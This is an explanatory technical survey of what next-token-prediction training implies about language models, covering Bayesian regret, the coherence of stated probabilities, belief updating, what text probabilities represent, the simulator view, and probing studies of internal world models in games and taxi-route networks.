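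Suppose a network gives the next toss a 0.6 probability of heads when it reads the examples in one order and 0.4 when it reads them in another, and the right answer is 0.5. Each prediction has an expected regret of

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.6}+\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.4}\approx 0.029 \text{ bits}.$$

The average of the two predictions is exactly 0.5, so averaging removes all the regret. If the predictions were 0.7 and 0.5 instead, averaging would give 0.6 and remove only about half the regret. The remaining 0.029 bits would come from a bias that both orders share.

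Chlon and colleagues measured the regret of two Qwen2.5 assistant models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, after 256 examples. On sequences of two symbols, regret was 0.020 bits per prediction for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. On sequences of four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022. For scale, a predictor that gave a fair coin a 0.56 probability of heads would lose about 0.01 bits per toss.

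These small numbers describe a slightly repaired predictor, because Chlon and colleagues rescaled the models' probabilities to the permitted symbols and mixed in 1% of a uniform distribution. The rescaling changed little, since the permitted symbols already had more than 99.9% of the probability. A more serious limit is that after 256 examples, a predictor that reports the observed frequencies is almost identical to the Bayesian one. Chlon and colleagues acknowledge that a close match at that point therefore can't show that a model is Bayesian. By then, not knowing the coin's bias adds only about 0.003 bits per toss to the Bayesian predictor's loss, and the models' extra loss is several times larger.

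Shorter contexts separate the hypotheses better. After four examples from a four-symbol source, the models' order-averaged predictions were much closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the raw frequencies. Raw frequencies are a weak baseline, though, because they give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. Adding one to every count before computing the frequencies fixes this, and the models were about as close to this rule as to the Bayesian prediction. The add-one rule is also the Bayesian rule for a uniform prior, so the result shows that the models give some probability to unseen symbols, but not which prior they resemble.

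Other experiments by Chlon and colleagues show that order effects can shrink while log loss rises. When they renumbered the token positions in a Qwen2.5 prompt so that every example appeared to start at the same place, the variation between orders fell by a factor of 21, but the log loss rose by about 3%. Order effects also raise log loss more on some tasks than on others. On 1,200 exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, averaging over 16 orders of the examples reduced log loss by about 0.003 bits per question. On factual questions with retrieved passages, averaging over passage orders reduced it by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5 and 0.014 for Llama 3.1.

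Chlon and colleagues call their reply "a change of estimand", meaning that it measures a different quantity. Whether that quantity is the right one depends on what someone wants from the model. Log loss is the relevant standard for forecasting the next item of real data, and the models do fairly well by it. But the drug company needs the model to continue from its own output, where drift can build up, and a low loss on real sequences doesn't guarantee that it won't. Predictive Monte Carlo has the same problem because it reads a prior off long generated sequences. Low regret also doesn't rule out noticeable order effects. Chlon and colleagues prove a bound on how far predictions for two random orders can typically differ, but at a regret of 0.011 bits it still allows a difference of about 0.12 in the probability of heads.

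### Probabilities stated in words

So far, all the probabilities have been those the network assigns to tokens. A user can also ask an assistant for the probability of rain and read the number it writes. If it writes "30%", the network may have given the token "30" a probability of 0.4 or 0.9, and neither figure is the chance of rain. The chain rule combines the next-token probabilities into a single distribution over text, but nothing similar forces the probabilities an assistant writes in different answers to be consistent. Even an ideal minimiser trained on human text could state incoherent probabilities, because people do.

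Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that the laws of probability set to zero. One example is

$$P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B)=0.$$

All four models broke these identities in the same way as people. Sums with as many added as subtracted terms came out near zero, while those with more added terms came out too high. A pull towards 1/2 in every answer would produce this pattern. Suppose the coherent values are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and each of a model's answers is 0.8 times the coherent value plus 0.1. The model's answers are then 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 0.10 instead of zero.

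Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the pull comes from next-token training, which they compare to a theory of human judgment in which people imagine a few instances of an event and combine the count with a prior. The evidence for the link is thin. Their data don't distinguish this theory from a rival that attributes the errors to random noise, and all the models had gone through post-training. The models could also have learned the pattern from human estimates in their training text. The larger models were more coherent, which counts against treating these errors as a fixed consequence of the objective.

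The newest models bear this out, although the test is different. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, checked the law of total probability on seven models released long after those. In one item, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, a newspaper, may be careful or careless. Given the track records in the prompt, the newspaper is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure must therefore be

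$$0.258\times 0.114+0.742\times 0.374\approx 0.307.$$

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the direct answer with the one implied by the others. He measured the gap in log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also asked some questions in three different wordings to estimate how much of each gap persists when the wording changes.

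| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The persistent gap is a root-mean-square over fewer items, so it can exceed the average gap. It was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap. GLM's inconsistencies mostly vary with the wording, so averaging several answers would help, but Gemini's tend to persist when the questions are reworded.

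The gaps nearly vanished on the simplest items, where the prompt gave every number. They were largest when the prompt described reliability only in words and the claim combined several others. Direct answers tended to be higher than the implied ones for DeepSeek and Haiku, and lower for Gemini. Potash infers that the failures come from how each model was trained, not from a shared heuristic. This fits poorly with a single explanation based on next-token prediction.

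Longer reasoning didn't make the answers more coherent. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, but this is partly automatic, since two answers that differ widely can't both be near the truth. The estimates of the persistent gap rest on only 83 cases. All seven models also reason in text before answering, so the numbers they output come from a calculation and are very different from a base model's next-token predictions.

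### Updating on evidence

Probabilities can be coherent at any one moment and still change in the wrong way when evidence arrives. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tests how base models update, which makes it more relevant to the next-token objective than studies of assistants. Across five model families, larger and more capable models updated their credences on evidence in the context more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

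*Martingale Score* (2025) turns the second condition into a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The test compares a model's credence before and after reasoning or debate, over many questions, and checks whether the starting credence predicts the direction of the change. If credences of 0.7 rise to 0.8 on average while credences of 0.3 fall to 0.2, the model tends to strengthen whatever view it started with, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to agents that plan experiments, and interprets the opposite pattern as over-reaction.

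Both readings assume that the starting credences were about right. If a model gives 0.7 to claims that are true 90% of the time, its credences should, on average, rise as evidence comes in, so it would look entrenched even if it followed Bayes' rule exactly. Random noise in the stated credences also distorts the result. A starting credence that is too high by chance will probably be followed by a lower one, which looks like over-reaction.

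Training can directly improve how models update. Linlu Qiu and colleagues devised a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and learns after each round which one the user preferred. The assistant has to infer the user's hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. The researchers trained one copy of a model on the user's choices and another on the recommendations of a Bayesian program, which are sometimes wrong. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the results for Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights. The copy trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, and the copy trained on the user's choices agreed with it 69% of the time. Before this training, agreement was close to the one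 in three expected by chance.

Some of this advantage is built in, because the copies are scored on agreement with the program that supplied the first copy's training data. But the first copy was also closer to the program in ways that its training examples didn't directly show. Its uncertainty had a correlation of 0.61 with the program's, compared with 0.30 for the other copy. When it disagreed with the program, it gave 52% of its probability to the program's second choice and 17% to its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the other copy. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either copy's agreement with the program, so both passed this test for order effects.

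An ideal learner trained with log loss on the user's true choices would predict the posterior predictive distribution, which would usually favour the same flights as the Bayesian program, so the theory does not explain the gap between the copies. But the user may pick a flight that looked unlikely given the earlier rounds, so with limited data the true choices are a noisy guide to what the evidence supported. The program's recommendations don't contain this noise, which probably makes the Bayesian rule easier to learn.

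## What the probabilities are about: writers, text or the world

Suppose a base model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of Australia is". For the ideal minimiser, this means that 90% of the documents that reach this point continue with "Canberra". Some of the others name Sydney by mistake, and some continue with "a planned city", which is true but doesn't name the capital. The loss counts a false sentence exactly as much as a true one, so the 0.9 is not a measure of confidence that Canberra is the capital.

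### A misconception and two kinds of writer

Take the popular misconception that people use only a tenth of their brains. Suppose that general writers on the subject repeat it 80% of the time and experts 10% of the time, and that general writers outnumber experts by 3 to 1. With no other evidence, the ideal probability that a document will repeat the claim is

$$\frac{3}{4}\times 0.8+\frac{1}{4}\times 0.1=0.625.$$

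Now suppose that the document opens with a paragraph that is six times as likely to come from an expert. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of a general writer change from 3 to 1 to 3 to 6, and the prediction becomes

$$\frac{1}{3}\times 0.8+\frac{2}{3}\times 0.1\approx 0.333.$$

The prediction fell because the opening paragraph gave evidence about the writer but no new evidence about brains. Neither number is the probability that people use only a tenth of their brains, which is close to zero.

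What people write is still evidence about what is true. Suppose five experts judge the claim independently, each is right nine times out of ten, and four reject it while one repeats it. The odds against the claim are then 9³, or 729 to 1, although a sixth expert would still have about a 10% chance of repeating it. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* that when most judges agree and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than its share of the votes suggests. They add that this applies only in some domains. Experts who all learned from the same textbook, for instance, may share its mistakes. Inferring what is true from what people write therefore requires a further assumption about how reliable the writers are, and the loss doesn't directly score that assumption.

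Text can also be misleading about the world even when no writer is mistaken. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention a banana's colour when it is yellow. They also cite evidence that models favour heads when completing a report of a coin toss, even if the prompt specifies a fair coin, because heads is the more common outcome in the training text.

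### What the context leaves out

A writer's next word depends on what she knows, what she wants and what is happening around her, as well as on the words so far. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, therefore separates three distributions. The *full process* gives the probability of the next token *x* given both the context *c* and the circumstances *z*. The *text-only distribution* averages over the circumstances, weighting each by its probability given the context:

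$$p_{\text{text}}(x\mid c)=\sum_z p(z\mid c)\,p_{\text{full}}(x\mid c,z).$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution again, with circumstances in place of sources. The *model's own distribution* is the one the trained network outputs. More data and better training can bring it closer to the text-only distribution, but they can't supply facts about the writer's circumstances that the context doesn't reveal.

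Corielli illustrates the problem using a process that generates zeros and ones in two regimes. In one regime the symbols strictly alternate, and in the other each symbol is a fair coin toss. Suppose the recent symbols have alternated, so an ideal text-only predictor gives the alternating regime a probability of 0.8. It then predicts another alternation with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the coin regime is producing the symbols, the true probability is 0.5. The entropy of the prediction is 0.469 bits, while the true entropy is 1 bit. Corielli calls this difference a sufficiency gap and says the prediction has "false authority".

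The predictor is not overconfident on average, though. Among all the histories that justify a posterior of 0.8, another alternation follows exactly 90% of the time. Someone who could see the regime would be certain of the next symbol in 80% of these cases and have 1 bit of uncertainty in the rest, for an average of 0.2 bits. The text-only predictor is therefore less confident on average than a fully informed one, with a regret of 0.269 bits per prediction. Corielli's point is about individual cases, where a user who happens to be in the coin regime gets a misleading prediction and cannot tell from the text that it is misleading.

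People often respond to overconfident text by raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities before sampling. At a temperature of 2, the 0.9 becomes 0.75. This is closer to the truth in the coin regime, but in the alternating regime it raises the chance of an error from 10% to 25%. The predictor needs more information about the circumstances, which might come from a retrieved document, a software tool or a person.

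Corielli models this information as a signal that identifies the regime correctly with probability γ. A signal that points to the coin regime makes that regime the more probable one only if γ is greater than 0.8, the probability the text gave to the other regime. Such a signal lowers the predicted probability of another alternation from 0.9 to 0.82 if γ = 0.7, and to 0.65 if γ = 0.9. Only a perfectly reliable signal lowers it to 0.5. The calculation assumes that the predictor has learned what the signal means, but a network may have the right document in its context and still make poor use of it.

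### Estimating a distribution and giving an answer

Most users want an answer rather than a distribution. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) treats choosing the answer as a separate decision problem with its own loss. Wagner and Abend show that the ideal probabilities also depend on what the user wants. The table applies their distinctions to a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, assuming for illustration that writers mention heads slightly too often.

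| Distribution | What it describes | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | How texts about the toss continue | 0.7 |
| Event | How the coin lands | 0.6 |
| Response | The best single guess | 1 |

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who has to guess the outcome should always guess heads, and she will be right 60% of the time. If she guessed heads only 60% of the time, she would be right in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases. So a model that always answers "heads" may be giving the best possible answers while assigning heads a probability of only 60%.

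Such one-sided probabilities can come from ordinary next-token training. If people in the training text guess sensibly when asked to predict an unseen toss of this coin, nearly all of them say "heads". The ideal minimiser then gives heads a probability close to 1 after such a question, but 0.7 in reports of tosses. Wagner and Abend therefore criticise researchers who compare a model's probabilities for the word after "The keys to the cabinet" with its answers when asked which word is most likely to come next. Good completion probabilities would reflect how often writers use "are" and "is", while a good answer would almost always be "are", so a difference between the two is not in itself a defect.

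The same event can also have several wordings. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.2 to each of three sentences that report heads and 0.4 to the only sentence that reports tails. Heads is more probable, at 0.6, but the most probable sentence reports tails. To get the probability of an event from a model's outputs, one has to add up the probabilities of all the wordings that describe it.

Wagner and Abend go further and argue that the probability of generating an answer shouldn't be interpreted as confidence in it. If the aim is accuracy, a model asked for an obscure person's date of birth should always give the most likely date, even if that date is unlikely to be right. This is convincing for a model trained to give the best answer, but whether it applies to a base model depends on the kind of text. Wagner and Abend show that text probabilities equal event probabilities when writers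 have observed the outcome and always report it faithfully. Encyclopedia entries come fairly close to meeting this condition for dates of birth. If a base model spreads its probability over several dates in such an entry, the spread reflects uncertainty about what the entry says. Since the entry is probably correct, the same probabilities are a reasonable estimate of when the person was born. For popular misconceptions, however, the text probability can be a very poor guide to the truth.

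Wagner and Abend think that, of the methods they consider, only asking a model to state a probability is meant to estimate the probability of the event itself. But the stated probabilities can be incoherent, as the previous section showed, and they can be wrong even when coherent.

### Simulators and predictors

Since the ideal prediction depends so much on who might be writing, one could describe a language model as something that can play many writers. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, develops this idea for GPT, by which janus means any transformer trained on next-token prediction. The essay calls the network a *simulator* and the characters in the network's text *simulacra*. It compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern both a rock and a person pursuing a goal but don't have the person's goal. Similarly, a network can generate a ruthless smuggler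 in one context and a customs officer in another, and it can end the scene without regard for what either of them wants.

*Simulators* states this as a "prediction orthogonality thesis": a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any objectives, and with any level of skill up to the limit of its own capabilities. A better predictor doesn't have to simulate more skilled agents, because it also has to predict what foolish characters do next.

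For the ideal minimiser, the simulator description is exact. As with the coins in predictive Monte Carlo, generating a document token by token is equivalent to picking a writer from the posterior and letting that writer finish it. This also means that the generated text affects the posterior. In the example of the brain misconception, the context had left a one-third chance of a general writer. If the sampled continuation happens to repeat the misconception, Bayes' rule raises this chance to

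$$\frac{\frac{1}{3}\times 0.8}{\frac{1}{3}\times 0.8+\frac{2}{3}\times 0.1}=0.8.$$

Suppose a second misconception then comes up, which general writers and experts repeat at the same rates as the first. The probability of repeating it is now 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66, twice the probability for the first. Sampling the first misconception has made the rest of the document less reliable, even though the predictor has followed Bayes' rule throughout.

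People often call the character that a text implies a *persona*, and a later section discusses how post-training favours the persona of a helpful assistant. For a base model, a persona is usually less definite than the word suggests, because several kinds of writer may fit the same context and the mixture gives weight to all of them. The predictions alone also do not settle what counts as a writer. *Simulators* limits its claim to networks that have learned to do what the objective rewards.

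One objection to the simulator view is that it makes the network's task sound too easy. Someone compiling a table of products of prime numbers can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. If the table prints the product first, a predictor sees 8,633 and has to find the factors, which is harder. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, no known method would let an ordinary computer do this in a reasonable time. Researchers learn their results by running an experiment, whereas a predictor has to anticipate them from the paper's introduction and methods. A person can make a typing error without effort, but predicting it takes some knowledge of how she types. So the objective can reward abilities that none of the writers had. A network that acquired them might also work quite differently from a human mind, even if its output looked human.

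These examples show that the writers' ability doesn't limit how difficult the task can be, but they don't show what a particular network will learn. No one can reliably get a perfect score on a quiz that asks for next week's lottery numbers, yet a child might do well on the other questions. Real networks have limited capacity, and the most efficient way to predict a writer's systematic mistake is often to go through the steps that produced it. A network may therefore learn to imitate the writer in such cases.

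The examples are also hard to predict for different reasons. The context fully determines the factors of 8,633, so a predictor lacks only the computation to find them, and a larger network may do better. The result of an experiment, however, may depend on facts that the context doesn't contain, and then no amount of computation will remove the uncertainty, as with Corielli's regimes.

### How far prediction leads to the world

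The strongest claims about next-token prediction concern the limit, where a network's loss is as low as possible. *Simulators* argues that if the loss on new text keeps falling, the network must eventually learn every pattern represented in language, including common-sense reasoning and the pursuit of goals. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar argument using the example of a student interviewing a physics professor, who thinks in silence before answering. To predict a new answer accurately, an AI has to predict how the professor understood the question, what she knows and how she applied it. On this argument, an AI that can do so must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

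This is a good argument about a predictor that succeeds on such answers, but the objective rewards success on any one of them only slightly. Suppose expert reasoning about a rare problem would reduce the loss by 50 bits on one document in 10 million, and documents average 1,000 tokens. The average loss would fall by 5 billionths of a bit per token. A more general skill that reduces the loss by 5 bits on one document in 1,000 lowers the average a thousand times as much. A network with limited capacity will mostly learn skills that are useful across many documents. Some of those skills may combine to solve the rare problem, but the argument from the limit doesn't guarantee it.

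A different objection is that even a perfect predictor would only match the distribution of its training text. Given the prompt "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", a perfect predictor of present-day documents would continue with speculation, advertising or a statement that no cure exists, because nobody has published a cure and real documents continue in those ways. Even if the predictor had worked out a cure, it would give it a very low probability, because a high one would increase its loss. Making the prompt look like a medical textbook from 2050 would not avoid this, since present-day documents that begin like that are mostly fiction. Beyond some point, better prediction captures what people write more accurately, including their errors, without bringing the output closer to the truth.

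Prompts can shift the predictions towards better work, but by less than one might hope. Imagine a chess position in which human players choose an ordinary move 90% of the time and win half of those games. They choose a brilliant move 10% of the time and win 90% of those games. If the text announces at the start that the player to move will win, the probability of the brilliant move becomes

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9+0.9\times 0.5}\approx 0.17.$$

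The announcement raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.17, but the ordinary move is still much more likely, because so many winners played it.

The professor and Alzheimer's examples conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about what a predictor must be able to work out and the second is about what it outputs. A network might combine evidence from thousands of medical papers to predict the results section of another one, and still continue the Alzheimer's prompt with an advertisement. The distribution of the training text limits what the network's samples will usually contain, but not necessarily what it can compute. Developers may be able to bring out more of that ability with post-training.

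How much a network could learn about the world also depends on how well text narrows down what caused it. The same documents could fit many accounts of a writer's psychology, or of a disease. A scientist can run an experiment to choose between these accounts, but a network in training has no control over what its documents report. Even a perfect Bayesian might spread its posterior over many explanations.

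*I Predict Therefore I Am*, a 2026 conference paper, gives a more optimistic theoretical result. In its model, hidden concepts generate the tokens, and the text need not determine the concepts uniquely. Under conditions that the paper calls mild, it proves that the representations a network learns from next-token prediction approximate the logarithms of the concepts' posterior probabilities. This supports the idea that predicting text can lead a network to represent the causes of that text. But the posterior leaves the concepts uncertain when the text is ambiguous, and the theorem assumes that such discrete concepts generate text. The next section covers the empirical question of whether trained networks represent the state of affairs behind a text.

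### Why likely answers come out right more often

Next-token training may also affect tasks that have nothing to do with predicting a document. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned from the training objective that language models would do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where following a rule gives a single correct answer. They also expected models to do better on common tasks and, to a lesser extent, on probable inputs. The table shows some of their results for GPT-4.

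| Task | What varied | Accuracy, more probable | Accuracy, less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Version of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding with a simple cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |

Some of the mistakes look like good predictions of ordinary text. In one example, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence by moving every letter back 12 places in the alphabet. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but hardly matches the cipher. It decoded the same sentence correctly when the shift was 13, a version of the cipher that is more than 100 times as common on the internet.

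Bayes' rule offers a possible explanation for such errors. Suppose a network decodes a message imperfectly, and its partial result favours the right sentence over a wrong one by 5 to 1. If the wrong sentence is 20 times as common in ordinary text, the posterior odds favour it by 4 to 1. Weighing the evidence this way is sensible when reading a smudged letter, where the more natural wording is usually what the writer meant, but a cipher's rule leaves no doubt about the answer. A network that applied the rule exactly would give every wrong sentence a likelihood of zero, and the prior would make no difference. On this account, the errors come from imperfect decoding combined with a strong prior.

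The link to the next-token objective isn't certain, because GPT-4 had also gone through post-training. McCoy and colleagues left the effects of that stage for later work, arguing that next-word prediction probably shapes a model more because it takes up much more of the training. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested the idea again on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The model did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but the probability of the answer still mattered. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

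Task frequency mattered less than before. In the first tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare versions of the same task. To see whether the tasks were too easy, the researchers gave it lists of words that all began with *i*. It sorted these into alphabetical order much more reliably than into reverse alphabetical order. It also did better on the more common cipher when the answers were less probable.

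OpenAI hid the model's reasoning from users but reported how many tokens it contained, which gave the researchers another measure of difficulty. The model tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more to form acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, although its accuracy was 99.9% on the second letters and 100% on the first. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could affect both how the model generates its reasoning and how it chooses between possible lines of reasoning. They propose running code as one way to avoid the problem, because a program that shifts letters by 12 places works equally well on any message.

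The o1-preview results date from 2024, and reasoning models have improved a great deal since, so those accuracies don't show how large the effect is today. If newer models get nearly all such items right, accuracy will no longer reveal an effect of probability, but the amount of reasoning they need still might.

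## Whether the network tracks the state behind the text

Chess players can record a game as a list of moves such as "e2e4", which moves the piece on e2 to e4. The list doesn't show the board, but the board determines which moves are legal next. A network trained only on such lists might represent the *state*, which in chess is the position of every piece. Where the text leaves the state uncertain, it might represent a *belief state*, a probability distribution over the possible states. Or it might contain only *local rules*, such as "a knight that has just arrived on f3 can often go to e5", which work in many games without a representation of the whole board. A representation of a state or a belief state is a world model if the network uses it to predict.

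A full list of chess moves determines the position, so the belief state puts all its probability on one board. When a text leaves out something relevant, as a detective story does before the last chapter, the belief state spreads its probability over several possible states. A network could instead use local rules without tracking either the actual state or a belief state, or it could track most of the board and rely on local rules for the rest.

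### Why low loss leaves the question open

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) uses a version of Connect Four that continues until the grid is full. Players take turns dropping a disk into one of seven columns, and a move is legal if the column has room. A predictor that gives every column a probability of 1/7 in every context uses no information about the board, yet any move it predicts is legal until a column fills up. With 1,000 rows, more than 99% of the possible positions have no full column.

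This predictor also has a low log loss. If the players choose at random among the open columns, its loss is, by a rough calculation, about 0.03 bits per move higher than the ideal predictor's loss of about 2.8 bits.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a network generates exactly the legal sequences if, in every legal context, it gives positive probability to every legal next token and none to any illegal one. But a network can come very close to meeting this condition and still be far from tracking the state. Even perfect behaviour wouldn't show how the network makes its predictions, since a program that only counts heads can make the same predictions as a mixture of coins.

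### Reading a state from the activations

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next move in the board game Othello from lists of moves. They then trained probes, small classifiers that take the transformers' internal activations as input, to predict what is on each square, and the probes did so accurately.

A powerful probe could itself calculate the board from any record of the moves, because the moves determine the board. Many researchers therefore use linear probes, which can only form weighted sums of the activations, and compare the results with those from an untrained network. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes, a linear probe found the taxi's current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases, compared with 10% for an untrained transformer. So training had put the location into a form that is easy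 to read, although this doesn't show that the network uses it.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states. Their sources are hidden Markov models, which here emit a token at each move between states. One simple source emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. It has three states, one for each token it can be about to emit. A reader who joins at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. After each token, Bayes' rule reweights the states by how probable they made that token, and the source moves on to its next state. In symbols,

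$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

Here η is the row of probabilities before token *x*, and η′ is the row after it. *T*<sup>(x)</sup> is a table of the probabilities of emitting *x* while moving from one state to another. The denominator is the probability of *x*, and dividing by it makes the new row sum to 1.

| Context | About to emit 0 | About to emit 1 | About to emit a random bit | Probability that the next token is 1 |
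|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In three of these contexts, the correct prediction is the same but the beliefs differ. A network that kept only the prediction would predict later tokens less well. After "0, 1" and any further token, the next one is certain to be 0, while after "1, 0" and another 0, the next is certain to be 1. So training a predictor on one token at a time still favors keeping information about the more distant future.

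With three states, each belief is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities for all three. The points for all possible contexts form the predicted geometry, which researchers can calculate from the source before they examine any network. For a source called Mess3, with three states and three tokens, the points form a fractal because Bayes' rule repeatedly maps the triangle into itself, once for each token.

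Shai and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer on Mess3 and recorded its 64 final-layer activations for every possible input. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of these activations that best matched the correct beliefs. When they plotted these sums, the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training, and it was still there when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed into the centre of the triangle, so the regression alone did not produce the fractal.

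In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so any accurate predictor must carry equivalent information. A better test is a source that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the corresponding points in the transformer matched distances between beliefs (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than distances between next-token predictions (0.31). The network had kept distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next token. The geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers. It was missing from the last layer, which only has to produce the next prediction.

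Keenan Pepper also found belief geometry for the same sources in recurrent networks. The five clusters that Agarwal and colleagues found in Mamba in 2025, one for each hidden state, are a related result. But these sources are tiny, with three to five hidden states in Shai and colleagues' experiments. A belief state for a real board game would need far more dimensions than the network has activations, so the network would have to compress it, and nobody knows what it would drop. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether their transformers use the geometry to update. The geometry isn't necessary for good prediction either, since a transformer with weights set by hand predicts the three-bit source perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

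### Altering the state

Researchers can test whether a network uses a representation by changing it and checking how the predictions change. Li and colleagues altered the Othello network's activations so that the probe decoded a different board, and the predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on that board. Neel Nanda and others later argued that the board representations found by linear probes also causally affect the predictions. But the 2024 post *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* argued that the network's representation of the board is fragmented. Both could be right, because many local rules, each covering a few squares, could together compute most of the board.

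Interventions also work on large language models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a pattern of activations in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input is English text, text in another language or a picture. When Anthropic amplified the pattern, the model mentioned the bridge constantly, even naming it when asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's. This shows that the pattern influences the output, but not that the model tracks a changing situation, which Beckmann and Queloz treat as a further kind of understanding. Amplification this strong also puts the network in a condition that never arises in normal use, and the intervention may change only one of several mechanisms for the same task.

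Evidence from chess suggests that the board a probe can read from a network's activations can have little influence on the network's moves. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on six sets of games, with four training objectives, and fitted a linear board probe to the last layer of each. In every network, the direction of change in the last-layer activations that would improve the move prediction was almost perpendicular to the direction that would improve the probe's board. They then let an opponent choose moves that made the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. In the networks trained on the three largest sets with the next-token objective, only 14% to 19% of the resulting illegal moves would have been legal on the probe's board. In the other cases, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule out the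 move, but the network still produced it.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the board plays no causal part in the prediction. A last-layer probe can't establish this, because by that layer the network may already have used the board to work out the move. The belief geometry of the three-bit source was also gone by the last layer. Their results do show that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee legal moves. Training the network and the probe together, which might have forced the network to rely on the board, made a negligible difference.

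### Testing behaviour on unusual sequences

One can also test whether a network tracks the state without examining its internals. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, implies that for any two distinct states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. The difference may appear only after many steps. Vafa and colleagues show two Connect Four positions that have the same legal next moves and take at least four moves to tell apart. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both.

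They therefore test longer continuations in two ways. In the *compression* test, two sequences lead to the same state, and the network should allow the same continuations after both. In the *distinction* test, two sequences lead to different states, and if a continuation is legal after only one of them, the network should allow it only after that one.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a start, a destination and then directions such as "N" or "SW". One set of routes contains shortest paths, another shortest paths on maps with distances randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third random walks. On new pairs of start and destination, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes were possible, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest.

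| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Possible routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Altered distances | about 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

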